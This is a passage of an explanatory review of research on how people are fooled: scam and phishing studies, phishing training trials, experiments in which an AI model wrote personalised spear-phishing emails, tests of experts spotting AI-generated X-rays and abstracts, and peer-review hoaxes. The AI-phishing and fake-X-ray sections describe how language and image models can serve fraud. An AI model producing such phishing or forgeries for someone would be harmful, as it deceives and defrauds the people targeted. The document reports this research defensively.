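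When Yu and colleagues excluded the 82 people with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained statistically significant. The sceptical group still had the highest average scores for financial literacy and cognition, so a larger experiment might have found that these help too. The result for scam awareness may also be partly circular. If the scale asked about difficulty ending phone calls, as the earlier Rush questionnaire did, it would partly have used people's phone habits to predict their behaviour on the phone.

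The sceptical group had higher cognitive scores than the people who didn't engage. Yu and colleagues suggest that people with severe impairments may be unable to respond to a solicitation. This resembles McGuire's point about reception, since a scam can't persuade someone who never takes it in.

People in the trusting group were, if anything, less likely than the sceptics to have reported a past fraud. Only 7 and 12 people in the two groups had reported one, so the difference may be due to chance. Earlier victims may also have learned to be careful, or the people who are easiest to fool may be the least likely to notice. A survey about past fraud would not have identified the people who trusted this caller.

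About a quarter of the trusting group gave no personal information, so the 16.4% is not an estimate of how many would have lost money. On the other hand, the agent used little pressure and represented an agency that nobody had heard of. A real fraudster would have pushed harder and probably claimed to be from Social Security itself.

### Teaching employees to spot phishing

If awareness of scams protects people, teaching it should help. Employers have tried this on a large scale with phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks, a practice known as embedded training.

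Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested phishing training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months in 2023, they sent out ten different fake phishing emails. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was just 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

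Employees also had to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

The content of the email mattered far more than training. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An employer whose test emails happened to become less convincing each month would see fewer failures and might wrongly credit the training. By the end of the study, 56% of the employees, who included doctors, nurses and IT staff, had clicked at least once.

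Few people read the training. Over half the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Some of the training pages were interactive and asked questions about an example email. Among people assigned to these pages, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who hadn't. But people who finish the training may be more careful to begin with.

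Ho and colleagues think this self-selection is not the whole explanation, because completing a non-interactive page brought no such benefit. But people could complete those pages by scrolling down and clicking a button, whereas the interactive ones required them to answer every question, so finishing an interactive page may be a better sign of a careful person. To find out whether the questions themselves helped, researchers would need to get a random group of employees to complete them.

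An earlier experiment found that training could do harm. For *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a large company sent eight fake emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The half assigned to receive training clicked 3,593 times, while the other half clicked 3,087 times. Employees could ignore the training page, and some may have misunderstood it. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it made them feel safe. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 employees invited completed the questionnaire.

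Ho and colleagues summarise a smaller 2024 study by Lain and other colleagues. In that study, training did reduce failures slightly, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. This suggests that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson.

Reminders seem to work best when they arrive with the suspicious message. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees clicked on about 10% of the emails without a warning, but on fewer than 4% of those with a short notice at the top saying the message looked suspicious. A longer notice listing the reasons was not significantly more effective. These results fit Stanovich's view that people often need a prompt to use the ability they have. However, the results may exaggerate the benefit of the notices, because the company put them only on its fake emails and some employees may have learned that a notice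 meant a test.

### Repeat clickers and technical staff

Some people click more often than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing tests on 19,341 university staff and faculty. Of those who clicked on one fake email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked.

The researchers tried to separate two explanations for this gap of about 11 points. Some employees may always be more likely to click, or clicking once may itself make a person more likely to click again. They estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 points. They think stable differences between people explain most of the gap, but if the upper estimate is right, these differences explain less than half of it. Since everyone who clicked saw a training page, the researchers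 couldn't tell whether the page itself made people more or less likely to click again.

Clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by more when the two used similar tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. By the method that gave higher estimates, the increase was 4 percentage points when the emails shared no tactics and 11 points when they used the same ones. People may therefore be vulnerable to particular tactics rather than to phishing in general.

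People who never click may open few emails, so they aren't necessarily better judges. In the tests that tracked opens, employees opened only 35% of the emails. Without genuine emails for comparison, a click rate mixes people's ability to tell phishing from genuine email with their general tendency to respond.

There is little direct evidence on whether technical staff do better. Lain and colleagues sorted employees by how they used computers at work. Office workers, a group that included IT staff, accountants and marketers, clicked about as often as people who rarely used a computer. Employees who used one specialised program all day, such as shop workers with a sales system, were the most vulnerable. Grouping IT staff with other office workers could have hidden an advantage for the IT staff, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies with very specialised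 IT workers. They also cite earlier studies in which people with more computer experience were less susceptible.

Office workers did, however, report 22% of the fake emails to the company, compared with 10% for people who rarely used computers and 8% for the specialised users. Familiarity with computers may therefore help an employee's colleagues, whom a report can protect, more than it helps the employee.

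### Phishing emails written by AI

People once learned to look for bad spelling and grammar in phishing emails. AI systems can write without these mistakes, and can also research the recipient for spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Their tool searched the web for each person's work and interests, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an email tailored to that person.

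| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, lightly edited | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human edits | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could not detect a modest difference between AI and human experts. It does show that a good phishing email can fool many educated people. Participants were expecting messages, which may have raised the rates. But 41 of the 101 showed no sign of activity after signing up and may never have seen their emails, which would have lowered the rates.

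One participant trusted an email because it "included relevant information about my research". Specialists often publish their interests, projects and collaborators, and an attacker can use all of these. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email by hand, while the AI did both for about four cents. Attackers can now justify a personal approach to many people they would once have ignored.

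*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study, also found that people were less suspicious of AI-written phishing emails that seemed better personalised. The participants had moderate knowledge of phishing, yet they found the emails realistic and not very suspicious. The study measured ratings rather than clicks, and the researchers had asked participants to think about the emails, which recipients may not do on a busy day.

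In a larger test, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, sent about 9,000 university employees emails that seemed to come from inside the university. AI-written emails worked as well as those written by communications professionals. Student workers clicked and entered data more often than staff in other roles, though they were presumably younger and newer to the organisation. The 34 employees who answered a questionnaire after entering their data mentioned who the sender appeared to be, how relevant the email was and how urgent it seemed.

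Older people do not necessarily do worse than students. In a test by Reuters and Heiding, about 11% of 108 senior citizens clicked on AI-written emails, far below the 54% in the university experiment (Carrier Management, 2025). But the test used only nine emails for all 108 people, so it could not have tailored them to each person as the university experiment did. The seniors had also volunteered for the test.

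AI can also help detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show how often the model would raise false alarms in a real inbox. The AI models they tested detected more phishing when asked directly whether an email was suspicious than when asked what it was for.

### Security specialists who fell for it

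Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, and gives a weekly radio talk about scams. In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, he explains how he fell for a phishing email in March 2025. The email made him think he could no longer send his newsletter through the email service Mailchimp. He entered his password and a one-time code on a fake site, and within moments the attackers had exported about 16,000 subscriber records. The day before, he had discussed login methods that resist phishing with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

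He had spotted many similar emails before. This time he was jet-lagged, and the message was urgent without being alarming. His phone's email app hid the sender's address, which would have looked obviously wrong. By the time he saw the address on his computer, he had already decided to log in.

He also missed a warning sign that he understood well. His password manager, which fills in passwords only on sites it recognises, didn't fill in his password. Legitimate companies often ask customers to log in at a different web address from the one where they registered, so he had been typing passwords in himself for years without harm, which made the sign easy to ignore.

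Hunt's expertise helped more afterwards. He realised almost at once what had happened, changed his password and published an account of it 34 minutes after Mailchimp notified him of the login. These steps came too late to stop the automated export.

In 2011, hackers from the group Anonymous gained access to the email account of Greg Hoglund, founder of the security company HBGary. Writing as Hoglund, they asked a security specialist at Nokia who helped to run one of his websites to open its firewall and reset a password, and he did. The request seemed genuine because it came from Hoglund's real account and, as the emails the hackers later published show, mentioned passwords that an outsider should not have known. Checking the sender's address, which might have saved Hunt, would not have exposed this deception, but a phone call to Hoglund would have.

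Like the stories of famous victims, these cases don't show what share of targeted specialists are fooled. Another website operator who received the same Mailchimp email wrote to Hunt about it, but nobody knows how many specialists received and deleted it. Specialists also face many attempts over a career, which raises the chance of at least one mistake.

### Why a low individual rate does not protect an organisation

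An attacker who wants to get into a company's network may need only one employee to make a mistake. Suppose that each recipient of an email has a 2% chance of falling for it, close to the rate for the weakest emails at UC San Diego Health. If n people receive the email and each has a chance p of falling for it, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 recipients has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that nobody fails is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 87%.

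| Chance that each person fails | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

A training programme that cut each person's risk of falling for a phishing email from 2% to 0.5% would be a great success, but if everyone in a company of 1,000 people received the email, at least one would almost certainly still fall for it.

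Hiring mostly careful people doesn't solve the problem either. If 95 of the 100 recipients never fell for phishing and the other five fell for it 40% of the time, the average failure rate would still be 2%, but the chance that at least one person fell for it would be 92%.

The formula can also overstate the risk, because some emails fool many more people than others. If half of all phishing emails fooled nobody and the other half fooled 4% of recipients, the average would again be 2%, but a randomly chosen email would have only about a 49% chance of fooling at least one of 100 people. But attackers can raise that chance by sending more than one email. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that keeps encountering prompt injections (instructions hidden in what it reads).

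Having many recipients also helps defenders. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign targeted 100 employees of a company, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then remove the email before most people had read it. Reporting helps less against an attack like the one on Hunt, where the theft took only moments.

Some technical defences don't rely on anyone being alert. Ho and colleagues suggest that organisations with limited money may get more from these defences, such as physical security keys for logging in, than from training. A one-time code didn't protect Hunt because the attackers could pass it on to the real site. He already used a security key for his most important accounts, and says the same attack could not have worked on those.

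## Tests of whether experts can recognise AI-generated work

AI systems can produce convincing X-rays, research abstracts, student essays and short stories as well as phishing emails. In a blind recognition test, researchers mix genuine items with AI-generated ones and ask people which is which. Ordinary readers do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. It also cites accuracy of 46.6% on poems. If expertise protects people from forgeries in their own field, specialists should do much better.

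Four recent studies make it possible to measure experts' accuracy on genuine and AI-generated items separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 fake ones. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, showed 31 dermatologists three real photographs and one fake photograph of vitiligo, a disease that removes pigment from patches of skin. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, had eight urologists judge 60 abstracts describing 15 urology studies. For each study, one abstract was by its own authors and three were by AI models. Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025), in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, gave each of 28 clinicians who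 teach at Imperial College London four reflections on hospital placements.

| Judges and material | AI model | Generated items recognised | Genuine items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays (Wang and colleagues) | gpt-image-2, Gemini 3 Pro Image | 45% | 92% |
| Trainee dermatologists, skin photographs (Shapiro and colleagues) | ChatGPT-5 | 89% | 56% |
| Experienced dermatologists, same photographs | ChatGPT-5 | 36% | 39% |
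| Urologists, research abstracts (Hack and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 62% |
| Medical educators, student reflections (Wraith and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 57% | 79% |

The last two columns would add up to about 100% for someone who guessed, regardless of how suspicious that person was. The radiologists and educators did clearly better than guessing, and the urologists did only slightly better. The experienced dermatologists did worse, though they had only one fake to find.

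The radiologists were slightly better at telling real from fake (d′ of about 1.3) than the average participant in the headline experiments. They missed most of the fakes because they were strongly biased towards calling images real (c of about −0.8). Nobody had told the radiologists that four in five images were fake.

The urologists' confidence had no relation to whether they were right, and they agreed with each other about as often as they would by chance. Their small advantage may have come from differences in length rather than skill at reading. The human abstracts varied much more in length than the AI ones, so the urologists could have guessed that an unusually short abstract was human.

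### How much depends on the forgery

The same experts recognised some kinds of forgery much more often than others. The radiologists recognised 56% of the X-rays that the AI generated from a written description alone, but 34% of those it made by altering a real X-ray of a healthy person. The urologists recognised 57% of GPT-5.5's abstracts but only 40% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 used about twice as many numbers as the other writers, which may have made its abstracts seem mechanical.

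Results go out of date quickly. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists recognised images from CycleGAN, an older method, almost perfectly, but mistook more than three quarters of the images from diffusion, a newer method, for real or lightly altered photographs. In 2023, the eight experts in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* judged 84% to 100% of abstracts correctly, depending on the format. Hack and colleagues report that reviewers in another 2023 study, by Gao and colleagues, recognised 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts.

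### Experience and alertness

Experts do even worse when nobody has warned them that some of the work is AI-generated. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. They first rated the technical quality of X-rays, half of which ChatGPT had made. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only seven mentioned AI. Once they knew that some images were fake, they judged 75% of them correctly. Blum adds in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the radiologists had not known that ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

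Markers at the University of Reading had no warning either when researchers submitted GPT-4's exam answers under invented students' names. They missed 94% of the AI papers and gave them higher grades than real students' work, according to the IET's *Exam markers unable to detect AI answers in university papers*. Stanovich would expect both results.

Longer experience did not reliably help. The 17 radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience, which did not correlate with their accuracy, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than the others. Among the four radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study, the least experienced, with four years, recognised 5% of the hardest set of fakes, while the others, with 13 to 20 years, recognised between 30% and 46%. But with so few people, one unusually trusting reader could produce that gap.

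Experience seems to have made the dermatologists worse at recognising the fake photograph, since eight of nine trainees recognised it but only eight of 22 experienced doctors did. All three of the country's leading vitiligo specialists in the study thought it was real. After the researchers told them it was fake, all three pointed out that the man's facial hair was still dark where the skin beneath had lost its colour, which they would not expect in real vitiligo. None of the trainees mentioned the hair, and they had relied instead on a general sense that the texture was wrong.

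Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors recognised the disease so quickly that they didn't examine the picture critically. That would explain why they accepted the fake, but they also called about 61% of the real photographs fake, compared with 44% for the trainees. They were unable to tell real pictures from fake ones, rather than too trusting. Another possible explanation for the result is that the trainees, who were younger, had seen more AI images. Everyone judged the same fake, so a different one might have reversed the result.

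Most of these studies tested only people in the profession, so they can't show how much the experts' training helped. *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* compared dentists, dental students and laypeople, and all three groups recognised fewer than half of the AI-generated images. Nurse educators did not do much better in *Can AI Write MCQs?*, where they correctly told ChatGPT's exam questions from human ones only 51.4% of the time.

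### Artists and writers

Professional knowledge has helped more with art. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), non-artists could not distinguish human art from AI images. Professional artists did better, and the most experienced experts did best. They used their knowledge of materials and techniques to find physically impossible features or mistakes a professional would avoid. Image generators have changed a great deal since, so the result may no longer hold.

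Trained writers also judge prose differently from other readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes compete with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. In blind comparisons, expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models worked only from a prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges preferred AI writing in both cases.

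This experiment measured judges' preferences, not their ability to recognise AI writing, and a judge could prefer a passage while suspecting that a machine wrote it. But an editor who relied on her taste to keep out AI fiction would have done fairly well against the first set of models and badly against the second.

### Familiarity with AI writing

The people who best recognise AI-generated text are those who know how AI models tend to write. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether 60 magazine and newspaper articles were AI-generated. GPT-4o had written half of them. The articles required no specialist knowledge.

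| | Rarely or never used AI for writing (4 people) | Often used AI for writing (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles recognised | 57% | 93% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | about 3% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The people who often used AI for writing had not been trained to recognise AI-generated text. After one of them did almost perfectly in a first trial, the researchers found four more with similar backgrounds, and all four also did well. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the results, even with only five people.

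People without experience of using AI for writing took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas those with it knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experienced group also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes. But they used AI for tasks such as editing and copywriting, so their advantage may have come from skill with language rather than familiarity with AI.

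A larger experiment suggests that skill with language is not enough to recognise AI-generated text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one written by a human and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned the answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. People who had studied language and literature did no better than people who had studied computing. People who got no feedback were wrong more than half the time when they were most confident.

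How often these participants used AI made no difference, which seems to conflict with Russell and colleagues' result. The passages were only about 100 words long, so readers had little evidence to judge from. The type of use may matter too. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has no reason to study its prose, but an editor who revises its drafts reads closely and knows which sentences the AI wrote. Knowing this is similar to getting the feedback that helped in the Czech experiment.

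In the test of 17 radiologists, familiarity with AI did not improve detection, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM. The same distinction may explain this. Most of the radiologists hadn't known that ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, so they had probably seen few or no examples, even if they often used AI for other things.

General ability seems to help as well. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with higher fluid intelligence were better at recognising AI text, and another in which cognitive reflection and familiarity with deepfakes were related to accuracy. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers as a whole could not distinguish AI-written news from human news, but those who said they were more familiar with fake news did better (a correlation of 0.35). Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 articles but declined after about 30, and tired readers increasingly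 called everything fake.

Knowledge of a field helps an expert catch a forgery only if the forger makes a mistake and the expert thinks to check for it. An expert who is also familiar with the forgeries knows what to check. The vitiligo specialists knew their field, but they identified the flaw only after someone told them there was one.

### Whether the skill lasts

OpenAI released a stronger model, o1-pro, while Russell and colleagues were still running their tests. Four of the five experienced users recognised at least 90% of its articles as AI-generated, but the fifth recognised only 17%. This person took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

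The researchers then paid the five to list the clues they relied on, and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. One of the five missed all 30 of these articles. The others still recognised between 87% and 100% of them, although one also labelled 23% of the human articles as AI. A majority vote among the five was wrong about only one of 300 articles across all the experiments, partly because they looked for different things. For example, one noticed names that the models often gave people, while another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural.

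These models date from 2024, so the results do not show whether the same five people would succeed now. AI fiction does still contain clues. In *StoryScope* (2026), a program used only 30 features of how stories are told to separate human fiction from that of five AI models. It scored about 85% on a measure that counts both missed fakes and false alarms, and it still worked when the researchers edited the style. However, a program can compare thousands of stories, and a reader may not be able to learn the same clues from a few dozen.

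### Why most accusations can be wrong

Most recognition tests contain many more fakes than experts meet at work, which makes a judgement of "fake" look more reliable than it would be in practice. Consider an invented marker who catches 70% of AI-generated essays and wrongly accuses the writers of 20% of genuine ones. If one essay in ten is generated, then among 1,000 essays she will catch 70 of the 100 generated ones and accuse the writers of 180 of the 900 genuine ones. Only 70 of her 250 accusations, or 28%, will be right. In general, where p is the share of essays that are generated:

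P(generated | accused) = (catch rate × p) / [catch rate × p + false-accusation rate × (1 − p)]

Survey figures in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, suggest realistic values for p. The share of UK undergraduates who put AI-generated text straight into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. The table shows how many accusations would be right if the same shares of essays contained AI-generated text.

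| Judge | 3% generated | 12% generated | 50% generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented marker | 10% | 32% | 78% |
| Medical educators (Wraith and colleagues) | 8% | 27% | 73% |
| Frequent users of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | 46% | 79% | 97% |

Even the frequent users, who rarely accused anyone wrongly, would be wrong in about half their accusations if only 3% of essays were generated.

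A second opinion helps if the two markers make different mistakes. If one essay in ten were AI-generated, and the university acted only when two markers like the invented one were both suspicious after judging independently, 58% of accusations would be right. But the markers would catch only 49% of the generated essays, and their mistakes might not be independent. Many of the educators in Wraith and colleagues' study attributed spelling mistakes to students and flawless prose to AI, and two markers who shared that belief would both accuse the same careful student.

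Suspecting that a work is AI-generated can also distort how experts judge it. Hack and colleagues describe an essay contest at the medical journal *Stroke* in which reviewers correctly identified whether a human or AI had written an essay 50% of the time, yet were strongly biased against essays they suspected were AI-written. This bias would also have disadvantaged some human authors.

### Failing to recognise AI work and being harmed by it

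A urologist who thinks a person wrote an AI's abstract is wrong about its author, but she may still learn exactly what the study found. Her mistake matters more if the abstract is wrong. In the 2023 experiment on research abstracts, three of ChatGPT's 30 had wrong conclusions. Readers could catch those three by checking the conclusions against the data, without knowing who wrote them. Recognising AI prose would not protect readers from a person who made up the data, as some researchers have done.

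The 17 radiologists diagnosed what the fake X-rays showed about as accurately as they diagnosed real ones, at around 92%, according to JUCM. That does no harm in a training exercise, but in an insurance claim, correctly diagnosing a fake fracture helps the fraudster by supporting the claim.

Wang and colleagues warn that someone could alter an X-ray of their own healthy chest to show disease. The radiologists in the study recognised this kind of fake least often. When shown the fakes they had missed beside real X-rays of the same disease, the radiologists picked out 79% of the gpt-image-2 fakes and 84% of the Gemini fakes. An insurer checking such an X-ray would rarely have a matching image for comparison. Digital signatures and records of where each image came from would let the insurer check an X-ray without judging it by eye.

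## Fake and fabricated research that passed expert review

Most experts rarely have to spot AI-generated work, but judging research is part of their job. In peer review, a scientific journal usually sends a paper to two or three specialists, who point out its faults and recommend whether to publish it. Researchers have tested this process by planting errors in papers, and hoaxers by submitting nonsense. Fraudulent research has also passed peer review and come to light later.

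### Errors planted in papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer review*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses, and 16% commented on none. Some reviewers thought the paper was an ordinary submission and others knew they were in a study, but no group did significantly better than the rest.

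The *BMJ* then tested whether training would help. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a training package to use at home. On the second paper, both trained groups found about three of the nine major errors, while untrained reviewers found about two. By the third paper the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of ten trials, also concluded that training may make little or no difference to the quality of reviews.

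These counts make reviewers look worse than they are. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, unknowingly took part in one of the *BMJ* experiments. In a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had named three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to list more flaws if the editors wanted them, but they never asked. She scored only three out of eight, yet an editor who received her review would have made the right decision.

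But about a quarter of untrained reviewers in the training trial did not recommend rejecting the second paper, so they had not stopped early because they had seen enough to reject it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers who did not reject a paper had noticed fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them spotted the biased assignment of patients to treatments, compared with over 60% of those who rejected the paper. In an earlier study cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers did not realise that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions.

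Several reviewers catch more errors than one. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of spotting any given error, two reviewers would catch about half the errors and three would catch nearly two thirds. The real figures are probably lower, because some errors are easier to see and reviewers tend to find the same ones.

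None of these trials included non-experts for comparison, but reviewers differ in skill. In an experiment by Callaham and others, reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers did. The evidence on what makes a good reviewer is mixed. Schroter and colleagues cite research linking long training in epidemiology and statistics to better reviews, but *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* describes a study in which no type of training or experience predicted how well reviewers did.

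### Hoaxes

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately absurd article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. It argued that physical reality "is at bottom a social and linguistic construct". The philosopher Costica Bradatan blames group-think, which he thinks competition between academics encourages (*What's behind a successful academic hoax?*, 2022).

Sokal's hoax did not test peer review, because *Social Text* did not use it. According to the sociologist Lagerspetz (2020), the editors asked Sokal for changes and he refused, but they published the article because they wanted a respected physicist in a special issue on dialogue between disciplines. The editors appear to have relied on Sokal's credentials, which fits what Petty and Cacioppo call the peripheral route to persuasion.

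The journalist John Bohannon ran a much larger hoax for *Science*'s *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He invented a cancer drug extracted from lichen and sent versions of the same bad paper to 304 open-access journals, which were free to read and charged authors to publish. The paper claimed that larger doses had a larger effect, but its own graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received alcohol, which kills cells, while the comparison cells had not. Harvard biologists helped Bohannon make the mistakes obvious but dull, because the odd data in his early drafts had seemed interesting.

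| Hoax | Submissions | Accepted | Rejected | No final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokal (1996) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bohannon (2013) | 304 | 157 | 98 | 49 |
| Lindsay, Boghossian and Pluckrose (2018), as counted by Lagerspetz | 28 | 7 | 14 | 7 |

Bohannon's result is better evidence of journals skipping review than of experts failing at it. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign that anyone had reviewed the paper. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. So at most about a third of the 106 journals that did some kind of review had a reviewer who raised these problems. Most of the reviews dealt with layout and language.

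Critics objected that Bohannon had sent nothing to traditional subscription journals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) points out that without this control group, nobody can tell whether open-access journals are any worse. Bohannon replied in Columbia Journalism Review's *Openly accessible* (2013) that he had set out to test journals that charge authors, not to compare them with others. Of the publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those a librarian had already listed as "predatory" accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in a respected directory. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal that critics had accused of low standards, rejected it within two weeks of sending it out for review.

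James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose aimed their hoax at fields such as gender studies, which they thought put politics ahead of truth. By their own account, Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), they wrote 20 papers. When they had to stop, journals had accepted seven, they were still trying to publish another seven, and they had given up on six. One accepted paper was a study of "rape culture" among dogs at parks in Portland, Oregon. The journal *Gender, Place and Culture* chose it as one of twelve leading pieces to mark its 25th anniversary.

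Lagerspetz counted 19 papers, submitted 28 times, in the correspondence that the hoaxers had posted online. Two thirds of the final decisions were rejections. Lindsay has mentioned 48 submissions in all, which would make the success rate even lower. The journals that accepted a hoax had an average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of 0.89, compared with 1.58 for those that rejected one.

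The hoaxers had no control group either. They did not submit equally bad papers to journals in other fields, such as economics or chemistry, so their results can't show that gender studies is easier to fool. Lagerspetz mentions the Bogdanoff twins' publications in respected physics journals, which people often cite as a counterpart to Sokal's hoax. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), argues that review in any subfield shows only that a paper meets that subfield's standard. Adding more reviewers won't help catch errors that all of them tend to miss.

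The papers may also have been less absurd than the hoaxers claimed. In *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023), Geoff Cole compared the papers with the hoaxers' later descriptions of them. The hoaxers said that the dog park paper recommended training men like dogs, but the paper called this "purely metaphorical". Cole adds that the paper's invented data would have been extremely interesting if they had been real.

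Reviewers also improved the hoaxes. They wrote 37 reports, averaging about 1,000 words, on 11 of the papers and suggested 97 things to read. Lagerspetz concludes that three outsiders learned from the reviewers how to write an acceptable article. In *Standpoint*, the hoaxers agreed that practice and direction from reviewers had helped them, and called their project "largely uncontrolled". They said they had immersed themselves in a culture to learn its rules, and took their success as evidence that the rules were bad.

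The hoaxes were also ethically questionable. Lagerspetz argues that experimenters need their subjects' consent, or must at least avoid harming them, and that publishing invented data is fraud whatever the motive. The hoaxers considered the deception a necessary part of the investigation until journals began asking them to prove who they were. An editor whose journal had accepted Bohannon's paper complained that such stings damage the trust research depends on.

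### What reviewers take on trust

The supposed author of the dog park paper, Helen Wilson, claimed to have spent nearly 1,000 hours watching dogs. Reviewers asked for more detail on how she collected her data, and the hoaxers supplied it. The request was sensible, but the answer could only make the paper more convincing. Lagerspetz thinks reviewers have no real way to recognise invented data. His longer analysis, *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020), found that hoax papers did better when they claimed to be based on data.

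Reviewers mostly ask whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data. In a drug trial, for example, they check whether the groups were comparable, whether there were enough patients and whether the effect was large enough to matter. Honest researchers often fail these checks because patients drop out or the drug has little effect. Someone who invents a trial can make up data that passes them.

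The planted-error trials probably overstate how well review protects against fraud, because a reader who knew what to look for could see each planted error, while an invented dataset may contain no visible error.

Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* for 13 years, writes in *Peer review* (Smith, 2006) that peer review is unreliable at detecting fraud "because it works on trust". The *BMJ* required authors to hand over their raw data if asked, but it asked only once or twice and found that checking the data was difficult, expensive and slow.

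A rough calculation shows why journals don't check everyone's data. If one paper in 100 rests on invented data and a thorough check takes 40 hours, a journal that checked 1,000 papers would spend 40,000 hours to catch ten frauds, or 4,000 hours for each. Trusting authors is reasonable when nearly all of them are honest, but it makes it easier for the few dishonest ones to publish invented data.

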